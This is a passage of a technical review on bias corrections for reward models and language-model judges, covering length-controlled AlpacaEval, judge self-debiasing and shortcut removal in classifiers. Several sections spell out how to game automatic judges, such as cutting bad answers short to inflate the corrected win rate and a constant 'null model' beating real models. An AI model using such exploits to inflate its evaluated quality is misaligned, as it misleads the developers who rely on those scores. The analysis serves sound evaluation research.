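The choice of test set can also determine whether a correction helps. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues added a squared length term to the reward model's score and estimated the correction on test sets with different average lengths. Moving that average by 1.5 standard deviations changed the correction's effect on true quality from a gain of 0.14 to a loss of 0.10, with the same reward model and reference model.

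### Measuring the optimized model

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the untargeted features on the outputs of both optimized language models. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcome table uses exactly those quantities. The hard part is obtaining the measurements, because the developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of features, and a bias can still move to a feature that is not on the list. The method also compares averages, so it would miss a model that became overconfident on some questions and equally underconfident on others.

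Their advice for anyone who claims to have corrected a reward model follows from this:

- Use the corrected reward model in a short training run, or to select the best of many answers, and report the change in true quality.
- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers, whichever of them the correction targets.
- Report the overall size of the scores before and after the correction.
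- Repeat the test with at least two reference models from different families, and estimate the correction from differences between answers to the same prompt.

The outcome table also applies to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In that case, the developer compares the language models trained with and without the correction.

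### Two published corrections under selection

Comparing answers to the same prompt matters because a correlation across prompts can mislead. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 120 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 320 words that both score 3. Across all four answers, the score rises by about 1 point per 100 words, but within each prompt it doesn't depend on length. Subtracting 1 point per 100 words removes nearly all of the overall correlation but puts the 120-word answer 0.2 points below the 100-word one, creating a bias against longer answers.

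Lamparth and colleagues found this problem when they retested the length calibration from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the calibration cut the average size of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. They also retested Fein and colleagues' method of removing a direction. For both methods, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt. The table gives the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, using the matching figures from Fein and colleagues.

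| Reward model | AlpacaEval: uncorrected | Calibrated | Direction removed | GSM8K: uncorrected | Calibrated | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 |
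| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 |

The calibration worked well on DeBERTa. On the four newer models, it left a bias against length on AlpacaEval and a bias towards length on GSM8K. These biases were usually larger than the original one. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points with AllenAI-Llama-8B. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others. Nobody measured other features in the selected answers, so the losses could come from overcorrection or harmful substitution.

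Removing a direction did better, bringing the correlation closer to zero in nine of the ten cases. The adjusted win rate improved for four of the five reward models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B it fell to 46.2%, where 50% would mean no change, even though the correlation with length had almost disappeared. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The two papers share their first two authors, so an independent comparison of the methods would be useful.

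Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. Five show true quality falling in at least one setting, though two of these show it only in the retest. Another 12 report gains on the optimized model's own outputs but do not track a stated set of untargeted features. The remaining 13 do not measure quality on those outputs. None of the 30 measures confidence on the optimized model's outputs, although a length correction is likely to affect it.

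The survey shows a gap in the evidence, but many of these corrections may work well. Lamparth and colleagues say harmful substitution remains possible even for the 12 works that report gains, although a real gain in quality would rule it out according to their own table. Their concern makes sense only if the reported gains, such as higher win rates, do not reliably measure quality.

### Evidence for targeted corrections

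*BiasReducer* (2026) divides existing corrections into retraining the reward model, which requires new data, and editing a trained one, which applies a fixed correction to a bias chosen in advance. Bharadwaj and colleagues provide some of the better evidence for retraining. They used counterfactual data augmentation but kept the preferred answer the same. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model on the new pairs along with ordinary ones.

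They tested the result on 100 pairs of answers for each of the five features, and three people judged each pair. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority human choice on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often people and reward models preferred the answer with more of the feature fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench barely changed, so the correction did not noticeably harm general performance.

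Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. With 100 pairs per feature, the two increases could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection, because the original reward models favored lists about as much as people did and favored flattery less than people did.

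The new pairs make overcorrection likely because the added feature always appears in the rejected answer, so the reward model learns to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. This helps when the model starts with a strong preference for the feature, as with vagueness, but not when its preference already matches people's. Also adding the feature to some preferred answers would weaken the penalty.

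Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained reward models to correct several biases at once. Agreement with people improved for length, jargon and vagueness together, so correcting one of these biases does not have to make the others worse. But they tested the corrected models only on fixed pairs and benchmarks. A language model trained to maximize a corrected model's reward could still exploit a feature outside the five they studied, such as confidence.

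## Leaderboards scored by a language model: length control and its exploits

Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers and rank the models on public leaderboards. AlpacaEval, a well-known example, has 805 instructions, such as a question about how US states got their names. The model under test and a baseline model both answer each one. A judge model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the tested model's *win rate*. GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. The baseline's win rate against itself is 50% by definition.

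Language-model judges choose long answers too often, although people also prefer them. AlpacaEval's documentation reports that when two answers differed noticeably in length, an early version of the judge chose the longer one 68% of the time and crowd workers chose it 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the workers' majority choice in 62% of cases, compared with 66% for a single worker. The designers therefore did not correct for length at first. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, developers could raise their models' rankings by making the answers longer.

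### The regression

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. Let $m$ be the model, $b$ the baseline, $x$ the instruction and $\Delta$ the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

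$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The model term is the overall difference in quality. In the length term, the tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's gains little from more words. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ stands for the difficulty of the instruction and $\psi$ for how strongly difficulty affects each model. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the corrected win rate:

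$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

In an invented example with no instruction term, a model's answers to half the instructions are as long as the baseline's and win 40% of the time. Its answers to the other half are 400 characters longer than the baseline's and win 60% of the time, so the raw win rate is 50%. The standard deviation of $\Delta$ is 200, which makes the tanh term 0 for the first half and $\tanh 2 = 0.96$ for the second. The regression fits both halves exactly with $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.41$ and $\phi = 0.84$. Without the length term, it predicts a win rate of $\sigma(-0.41)$, or 40%, for every instruction. The corrected win rate is therefore the same as the model's raw win rate on the half where the answers were equally long.

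### What the correction achieved

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking six models for brief answers, detailed answers, or neither. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Model | Brief: raw | Brief: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
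| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The correction shrank GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10 and nearly eliminated Mixtral's. The normalized standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. In percentage points, though, most of the improvement came from those two models. The corrected scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 still vary by about 12 points, compared with 14 and 15 before. Some of that variation is probably legitimate, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

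Rankings also came closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Over 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, a small increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, reported a correlation of 0.91 on 20 leading models, which are harder to rank because they perform similarly. That was about the same as for the older benchmark MT-Bench and below the 0.94 of LMSYS's own rival benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto.

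The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places after the length correction. One open model, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with developers of open models exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers.

### Cutting bad answers short

The correction also introduced a weakness that the raw win rate doesn't have. Suppose a developer knows which half of a model's answers are bad and cuts those down to a few characters. The untouched answers are as long as the baseline's and win 50% of the time, while the shortened ones win 2%, so the raw win rate is 26%. But the regression's length term can account for the losses, with $\phi \approx 4$, and the corrected win rate is then 50%.

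These data have the same form as those in the earlier example, where longer answers also won more often. In that example the extra length helped answers win, whereas here the developer made answers short because they were going to lose. The regression cannot distinguish these two cases.

Dubois and colleagues added *regularization*, a penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model's quality first and only the remainder to length. If the penalty halved $\phi$ in the invented example, refitting the model term would give a corrected win rate of about 42%. That is less inflated than 50%, but cheating can still raise the score. If the full versions of the cut answers had been as long as the baseline's and won 20% of the time, an honest submission would have scored 35%.

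In their own test, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers in this way. The raw win rate was 3.7%, and the corrected win rate was 25.9% without regularization and 12.2% with it. They list the remaining adversarial gain as 8.5 percentage points (12.2 − 3.7). The raw win rate's gain appears to be 0.0 by definition, because the gain measures how far a corrected score exceeds the raw one. The raw score can still be manipulated, since asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its raw win rate by 14 points.

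The test shows that the correction can overrate a ruined set of answers. It doesn't show that a developer could climb the leaderboard this way. The leaderboard's GPT-4 entry, which may be a different version, had a corrected win rate of 38.1% with its answers intact. Cutting answers more selectively, as in the invented example, would be a better test.

The size of the exploit depends on the formula, as two alternative corrections show. One averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones, weighted equally. Its adversarial gain was 40.8 points, because a few good long answers can make up half the score. The other divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Its adversarial gain was only 3.6 points, less than the regression's, but it had a slightly lower correlation with Chatbot Arena (0.96) and was more sensitive to requests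 for brief or detailed answers.

### A constant answer that beat real models

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. Null models also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. However, responses containing only arguments for a high mark won less than 1% of the time.

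Length control did not create this weakness. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that the adjustment changes the overall win rate but none of the judge's individual verdicts. The null model's raw win rate was 76.9%, so the judge preferred it in most comparisons before any correction. Its scores on the other two benchmarks, which Zheng and colleagues report without length control, support the same conclusion.

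The correction did increase the effect of the weakness, adding 9.6 points to the null model's score and raising a less refined version's score from 59.5% to 76.8%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the response's short length, for which the correction compensates. Scores also rose when Llama 3 models were the judges, from 86.3% to 95.4% with the smaller model and from 91.6% to 95.1% with the larger. The null model therefore exploited a residual weakness in the judge that length control amplified, while the truncation exploit works only because of the correction.

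AlpacaEval's leaderboard is now mostly of historical interest. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, its last official update was in December 2024, so it includes none of the leading models of 2026. But length control is still in use. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports scores from Arena-Hard-v2, whose rankings include a length term.

### Judges that correct themselves

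Correcting the final score for length leaves the judge's other biases in place, and some of them are larger. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content and measured bias as the share of verdicts for one style minus the share for the other. The preference for formatted text over plain prose ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, and the preference for length ranged from −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured shorter answers, to +0.44 for Llama 3.3. Formatting may make an answer easier to read, but two human raters chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. Four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

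Soumik also compared ways of reducing these biases and found that each method had small, mixed effects on the biases it did not target. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49. Combining reasoning, a scoring guide and a second verdict with the answers swapped raised the formatting bias slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, but also raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. No method reduced the length bias of every judge.

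Swapping the answers could also overcorrect. In this method, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and a disagreement between the two verdicts counts as a tie. The judges had almost no position bias before swapping (at most 0.04). On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive, swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% because ties replaced correct verdicts.

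In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two debiasing methods that need no training. One warns the judge about a specific bias before it decides. The other, self-debiasing, asks the judge to check its first verdict for that bias and then decide again. They tested three judges on seven biases, including length, answer order, formatting, confident wording and fabricated citations. Self-debiasing improved accuracy in 20 of the 21 judge-bias combinations, by up to 15 points. Gemma 4's accuracy on the length test, for example, rose from 76.4% to 91.6%.

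Fabricated citations remained the hardest case. A warning raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, but self-debiasing raised it only to 84.4%. When reviewing its verdicts, the model typically identified the citation as fake but still labelled the verdict unbiased.

Yin and colleagues also tested a critic model that earlier researchers had trained on four of the seven biases. On the other three, it made the judges worse in five of nine cases. Lack of training on a bias can't fully explain the worse results, because the largest drop came on answer order, one of the four biases in the critic's training. The share of Gemma 4's verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

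A judge may also need to know which biases to look for. On the length test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.0% with no correction and 98.6% when it reviewed its verdict for length bias. It scored 97.8% when given a list of all seven biases, but only 94.8% when asked to look for "any systematic bias". Yin and colleagues conclude that a general review is nearly as effective as a specific one, which holds for answer order and sentiment but not for length.

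In the tests for citations, confidence and formatting, the wrong answer always has the attractive feature, so a judge that overcorrected and chose the plainer answer every time would get a perfect score. Yin and colleagues also tested each bias separately, so their results cannot show whether a judge told to ignore length starts to rely more on formatting.

### When adjusting a score helps

A developer who can't change the judge has to adjust its scores, which requires separating the judge's biases from real differences in quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't do this if every answer has its own unknown quality. Let $\theta_i$ be the quality of answer $i$, $x_i$ its length and $c$ the judge's preference for length. Leaving out the effect of answer order, the probability that the judge prefers $a$ to $b$ is

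$$\sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big).$$

Adding $\delta x_i$ to each answer's quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every probability unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether the judge is biased toward long answers, or is unbiased and long answers really are better. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $c$.

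AlpacaEval's regression avoids the problem by giving each model a single quality value for all its answers. It assumes that a model's long answers are as good as its short ones, after accounting for the difficulty of the instruction. Deliberately truncating bad answers breaks this assumption.

Whether an adjustment helps therefore depends on how length relates to quality in the data. On one part of LLMBar, adjusting for length and format raised agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%, although Xu and colleagues used those labels to fit the adjustment. On SummEval, where people tended to rate longer summaries higher, the ranking found 52% of the best summaries before the length adjustment and 43% after it. The benefit also varied by judge. In a test where length was unrelated to quality, the share of the best items found rose by 20 to 32 points for five cheaper judges, hardly changed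 for most leading models, and fell by 7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

One solution is to write the same content in a short and a long version. Both versions have the same quality, so $\theta_a - \theta_b$ is zero and we can estimate $c$ directly from the judge's choices between them. Another solution is to check the adjustment against a few trusted labels before using it.

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, show what such controlled edits can establish. *Residualization* predicts a score from surface features and subtracts the prediction:

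$$s_{\text{adj}}(x) = s(x) - \hat g(u(x)),$$

where $u(x)$ holds the features of answer $x$ and $\hat g$ is a linear model fitted on other answers. Weon and Kang took 353 programming problems and wrote four solutions to each: correct and faulty code, with and without added comments. Running the code confirmed which versions worked. An older public reward model preferred plain correct code to commented faulty code only 50.7% of the time. Adjusting for several format features raised this to 58.6%. The effect of comments fell by about 0.12 points on the reward model's scale, and the margin between correct and faulty code barely changed.

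Adjusting for length alone made one bias much worse. The reward model gave higher scores to code with explanatory text at the top but lower scores to code with a single bare comment. Both additions make the code longer, and the length adjustment raised the scores of both. This reduced the penalty for a bare comment but increased the bonus for explanatory text on correct code from 0.08 to 0.62. Weon and Kang used a simple length correction for individual scores, so the result does not carry over directly to AlpacaEval's comparisons. Even the adjustment for several features did not transfer reliably to three other styles of comment. It overcorrected on one, reduced the bias on another and increased it on the third.

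In a test without controlled edits, where the task was to find the sentence that answers a question, residualization raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.882 on the examples where surface features alone gave the wrong answer, but lowered it from 0.932 to 0.836 across all examples. The same trade-off appeared in every natural dataset where that subset improved. Selecting the subset requires the correct labels, so a developer can't apply the adjustment only where it helps. On SNLI, the adjustment also made the surface cue easier for a nonlinear probe to recover, raising the probe's score from 0.581 to 0.827. Weon and Kang therefore recommend reporting the adjusted score beside the raw one and never in its place.

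Newer judges may need less adjustment of this kind. In a question-answering test, surface features explained 31% of the variation in an older model's scores but 3% of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's. Three other recent judges showed almost no linear dependence on format in the code test, though four results are too few to show how common this is.

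## Why removing one shortcut can make another more harmful

When Li and colleagues applied bias reduction to the background shortcut in UrbanCars, their networks got worse at classifying pictures where only the object was misleading. This may have happened without the networks giving the object more weight. Alavi analyses a linear classifier in which removing one shortcut causes new errors on another, even though the second shortcut's weight never changes.

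Each input in this model has a core feature and some shortcuts, and each of these cues points to one of two equally common labels. Cue $j$ points to the correct label with probability $r_j$, and for a given label the cues are independent of one another. By Bayes' rule, a cue then raises the log-odds of the label it points to by

$$w_j = \log\frac{r_j}{1-r_j},$$

and logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these weights. The classifier adds up the weights behind each label and picks the label with the larger total. To treat a shortcut, a developer replaces it with a coin flip in every training example. Its reliability falls to one half and its weight to zero. The other weights stay where they were, since each depends only on how reliable its own cue is.

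Suppose the core feature is right 80% of the time (weight 1.39), shortcut A 90% (2.20) and shortcut B 85% (1.73). The table covers inputs on which the core feature is right. It gives the *margin*, which is the total weight for the correct label minus the total weight against it. The classifier is correct when the margin is above zero.

| Shortcuts pointing to the wrong label | No treatment | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
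|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.32 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| A only | 0.92 | 3.12 | −0.81 | 1.39 |
| B only | 1.85 | −0.35 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| A and B | −2.55 | −0.35 | −0.81 | 1.39 |

Before treatment, either shortcut can be wrong without causing an error, because the core feature and the other shortcut together outweigh it. After A is removed, an error in B is enough to make the classifier wrong, because B's weight is still 1.73 and only the core feature's weight of 1.39 counts against it.

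The worst margin has improved from −2.55 to −0.35, although the answer is still wrong. But someone who wants to cause an error used to have to change both shortcuts and now has to change only B. The newly broken inputs, where only B is wrong, are also common. They make up 13.5% of data like the training data, while inputs where both shortcuts are wrong make up 1.5%.

Average accuracy on such data is 94.1% with no treatment and falls as each shortcut is removed. With A removed it is 85%, because B outweighs the core feature whenever they disagree, so the classifier follows B. With both removed it is 80%, the reliability of the core feature itself. The classifier then gets all four groups in the table right, but it can no longer use the shortcuts on inputs where the core feature is misleading.

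### When a group gets worse

Let $w_c$ be the weight of the core feature, $U$ the set of untreated shortcuts and $F$ the set of shortcuts that point to the wrong label in some flip group. The margin of that group is

$$M(F) = w_c + \sum_{j \in U,\; j \notin F} w_j \;-\; \sum_{j \in U,\; j \in F} w_j .$$

Removing a shortcut $j$ that was right in a group lowers the group's margin by its weight, $w_j$. The classifier's prediction for the group therefore changes from right to wrong exactly when $0 < M(F) \le w_j$, where $M(F)$ is the margin before removal. In the example, the group with only B wrong had a margin of 1.85, and A's weight is 2.20, so removing A lowers the margin to −0.35 and makes the prediction wrong.

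The worst case is the group in which every untreated shortcut is wrong, and its margin is $w_c - \sum_{j \in U} w_j$. Removing any shortcut deletes one of the negative terms, so this margin always rises and worst-group accuracy cannot fall. However, worst-group accuracy can stay at zero for a long time while the classifier starts to misclassify a much more common group.

Removing only some shortcuts is enough if the core feature outweighs all the remaining ones combined, and removing the heaviest first gets there fastest. If B were right only 70% of the time (weight 0.85), removing A alone would leave a worst margin of 0.54, and no group would fail.

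All of this assumes that the shortcut is removed completely. If the developer randomizes A in only half the training examples, A still agrees with the label 70% of the time and keeps a weight of about 0.85. In Alavi's simulations with half the data edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the treated shortcut still contributed to the classifier's predictions.

It also assumes that the edits leave the core feature unchanged. Suppose editing mistakenly reverses the core feature in a share $\delta$ of the edited examples while keeping the old label. The core feature's reliability in training drops from $r_c$ to $r_c(1-\delta) + (1-r_c)\delta$. With A removed and B right 70% of the time, one faulty edit in six lowers the core feature's reliability from 80% to 70%. The classifier then gives B as much weight as the core feature, and the repair no longer works.

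If the training data contain no exceptions, the log-odds are infinite, so these weights make no sense. Gradient descent then tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, and a cue's contribution becomes the square of its size in the input, so conspicuous cues contribute most. Alavi proves that the same additive rule also holds in this case.

### Tests on networks

Deep networks are nonlinear, so the cues inside them don't necessarily add up. Alavi tested this on small photographs of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training scored 99.2% on similar pictures and 0% on its worst flip group.

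Alavi then trained networks with every combination of treated shortcuts, five runs each, and tested them on all 16 flip groups. This gave 512 comparisons of accuracy on one group before and after one more shortcut was treated. Accuracy changed significantly in 371 of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction: down if the newly treated shortcut had pointed to the correct label in that group, up if it had pointed to the wrong one. Where it had pointed to the correct label and at least one untreated shortcut still pointed to the wrong one, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

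Almost any classifier that combines evidence would do worse after losing a helpful cue, so predicting the sign of the change is a weak test. Predicting its size is a better one. Alavi measured how much each shortcut on its own moved the network's score for each picture, added these effects up, and used the totals to predict accuracy on groups with several wrong shortcuts. The predictions explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy, so the effects of the cues in these networks are close to additive.

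Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.7% with two shortcuts treated, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. The rule explains why it stayed low until all four were treated. Every shortcut here outweighs the core feature, so a single untreated one is enough to make the classifier fail on some group. Accuracy on pictures like the training data fell to 73.0% with all four treated.

One prediction failed, which was that removing another shortcut should not change a group's accuracy once all the shortcuts that point to the wrong answer have been treated, because every cue that still counts points to the right one. These groups lost 8.5 points on average. Most of the loss came when the last shortcut was treated (24.5 points), and the other cases lost 1.8. The rule covers only inputs on which the core feature is right, but this network often could not tell a cat from a dog and had relied on the shortcuts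 to get those pictures right. The same loss lowers average accuracy to 80% in the worked example, so the failure concerns the assumption of an intact core feature more than the additive rule. It does make the 97.6% a little less impressive, because about 45 of the 362 successes are drops in groups where the simple rule implied no change.

The damage was larger with eight shortcuts. Alavi treated four of them exactly and left the other four untreated. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 100% on groups where only treated shortcuts were wrong, but fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups where only untreated ones were wrong. Of the 15 groups in the second category, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. The remaining four groups each had just one wrong shortcut, which the three other untreated shortcuts could still outweigh.

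The third test used real bird photographs pasted onto land or water, as in Waterbirds, with a semi-transparent stock-photo watermark as a second shortcut. The background matched the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. Accuracy in percent was:

| Treated | Only background wrong | Only watermark wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
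| Watermark | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

The pattern matches the worked example but is much milder, because the network can recognise the birds. On average, the bird moved the network's score by more than the background and watermark combined, so the rule applied to these averages predicts no failing group. The errors come from the minority of pictures where the bird is hard to make out. These results therefore fairly test only the direction of the changes, and all 12 changes of at least a point that were consistent across runs went in the predicted direction.

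The untreated cue's effect on the score also grew, which the linear model does not predict. Treating the background raised the watermark's effect from 2.6 to 3.3, and treating the watermark raised the background's from 4.4 to 5.0. The scale of the scores also changed, so these increases don't necessarily mean that the classifier relied more on the untreated cue. In the one run with a published log, treating the background increased the watermark's effect by 9% and the effect of swapping in a bird of the other class by 33%. The watermark's effect therefore shrank relative to the bird's, which makes lost support look like the main cause of the added harm.

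Faulty edits did more harm than partial treatment did. When 5% of the background edits also pasted in the wrong kind of bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the 66.5% of an untreated network. When both shortcuts were treated, the same error rate lowered accuracy by less than two points.

### When the other shortcut's weight does rise

The weights in Alavi's logistic model stay fixed because the data determine them completely. When there are fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and removing a shortcut can change which set training produces. Khani and Liang (2020) study linear regression under this condition in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*.

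One of their examples has three core features and a target $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$. The shortcuts are $s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3$. The only training example is $z = (1, 0, 0)$, so $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ all equal 1 and $y$ equals 2. Of the weights that fit this example, training finds those with the smallest sum of squares, which splits the 2 equally into ⅔ each on $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Removing $s_2$ leaves a weight of 1 each on $z_1$ and $s_1$, so the weight on $s_1$ rises by half.

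The model also gets worse at $z_2$, which did not vary in the training data. Its implied weight on $z_2$ was −2 through $s_1$ and is now −3, while the true value is +2. Khani and Liang show that, with two shortcuts, this happens when the shortcuts are positively correlated in the training data, meaning that they overlap in the directions the examples cover.

The same setting shows why removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even if the shortcut adds no information about the target. Suppose $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, the shortcut is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, and there is again a single training example, with $z = (1, 0)$. Without the shortcut, the model learns $2z_1$ and ignores $z_2$. With it, the model puts weight 1 on both $z_1$ and $s$, which amounts to $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. If $\alpha = 2$, this is exactly right, and removing the shortcut lowers accuracy. If $\alpha = -2$, the shortcut doubles the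 error on $z_2$. The training data are identical in both cases, and Khani and Liang prove that balancing the shortcut against the target doesn't determine whether removing it helps or hurts either.

The experiments with real photographs used 1,000 labelled CelebA faces. The network had to predict whether a person wears lipstick, and it received "wears earrings" as a separate yes-or-no input. Removing that input lowered average accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%, but accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings and no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both.

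In a second comparison, removing a hair-colour input made the network slightly more sensitive to the earrings input. The gap between its ordinary accuracy and its accuracy with the earrings input set to the worse value grew from 15.4 to 16.8 points. The photographs still showed everyone's hair and ears, so the test covers only the explicit inputs, not all the information available to the network.

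Khani and Liang recovered some of the lost accuracy by having the network with the earrings input label 50,000 unlabelled faces, then training a network without that input on both those labels and the original ones. The second network reached an average accuracy of 83.2% and kept nearly all the gain for people who wear only earrings. More labelled data also reduces the problem, because it leaves fewer directions unseen.

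Removing a shortcut causes a different kind of loss when the task partly depends on that shortcut. A classifier cannot tell from word overlap alone whether one sentence entails another, but it still has to compare their words. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that projecting overlap out of RoBERTa's vectors caused a large drop in accuracy on the task, while projecting out punctuation made little difference. More data would not prevent this drop, because the projection also removes features that combine overlap with something the classifier needs.

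### The earlier cases compared

Lost support is one of several reasons a weakness can turn up after a repair. The weakness may also have been there all along (a *leftover weakness*), an optimizer may have moved to a different flaw in a score, or the repair may have overcorrected. The table gives the best-fitting explanation for each case.

| Case | Best explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars with labels for one cue | Lost support | The other cue's gap widened while accuracy with both cues wrong rose |
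| Sentence pairs with a hidden cue | Lost support | The known cue had been outweighing the hidden one |
| Carton watermark after texture training | Mostly leftover weakness | The ordinary network already had it |
| Word overlap in BERT's activations | Leftover information | The loss does not penalize recording it |
| Intersections of protected groups | Leftover weakness | Single-attribute corrections usually reduced these gaps too |
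| Constant answer on AlpacaEval | Leftover weakness | It beat real models before length control |
| Length penalty in language-model training | Optimizer moving | The reward model stayed fixed while the answers changed |
| Edits that change one core feature | Overcorrection | They also cancel the core features that nobody edited |
| Newer reward models that dislike long answers | Overcorrection | The original bias has reversed |
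| Deliberately shortened answers on AlpacaEval | Overcorrection | The adjustment excuses answers that are short because they are bad |

Results on UrbanCars fit the rule surprisingly closely in places. Once a classifier gives a shortcut no weight, it should not matter whether that shortcut indicates the right class. After balanced subsampling with background labels, accuracy was 56% when only the object was misleading and 57% when both cues were. The corresponding difference was similarly small with object labels. It was larger with GroupDRO, as expected if GroupDRO only partly removes a cue.

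CutMix lowered accuracy when both cues were wrong, but according to the rule, removing a cue alone can't make the worst case worse. CutMix must also have increased the weight given to the background or reduced the weight given to the car.

On the sentence-pair tasks, it is harder to tell whether removing the known cue increases the hidden cue's weight. On the two tasks that BERT could not learn, the core feature has a weight of about zero, so once the known cue is gone, even a hidden cue with a tiny weight determines the prediction. Its influence can therefore rise to nearly 1 without any increase in weight, but Ravichander and colleagues' measurements cannot distinguish this from a real increase.

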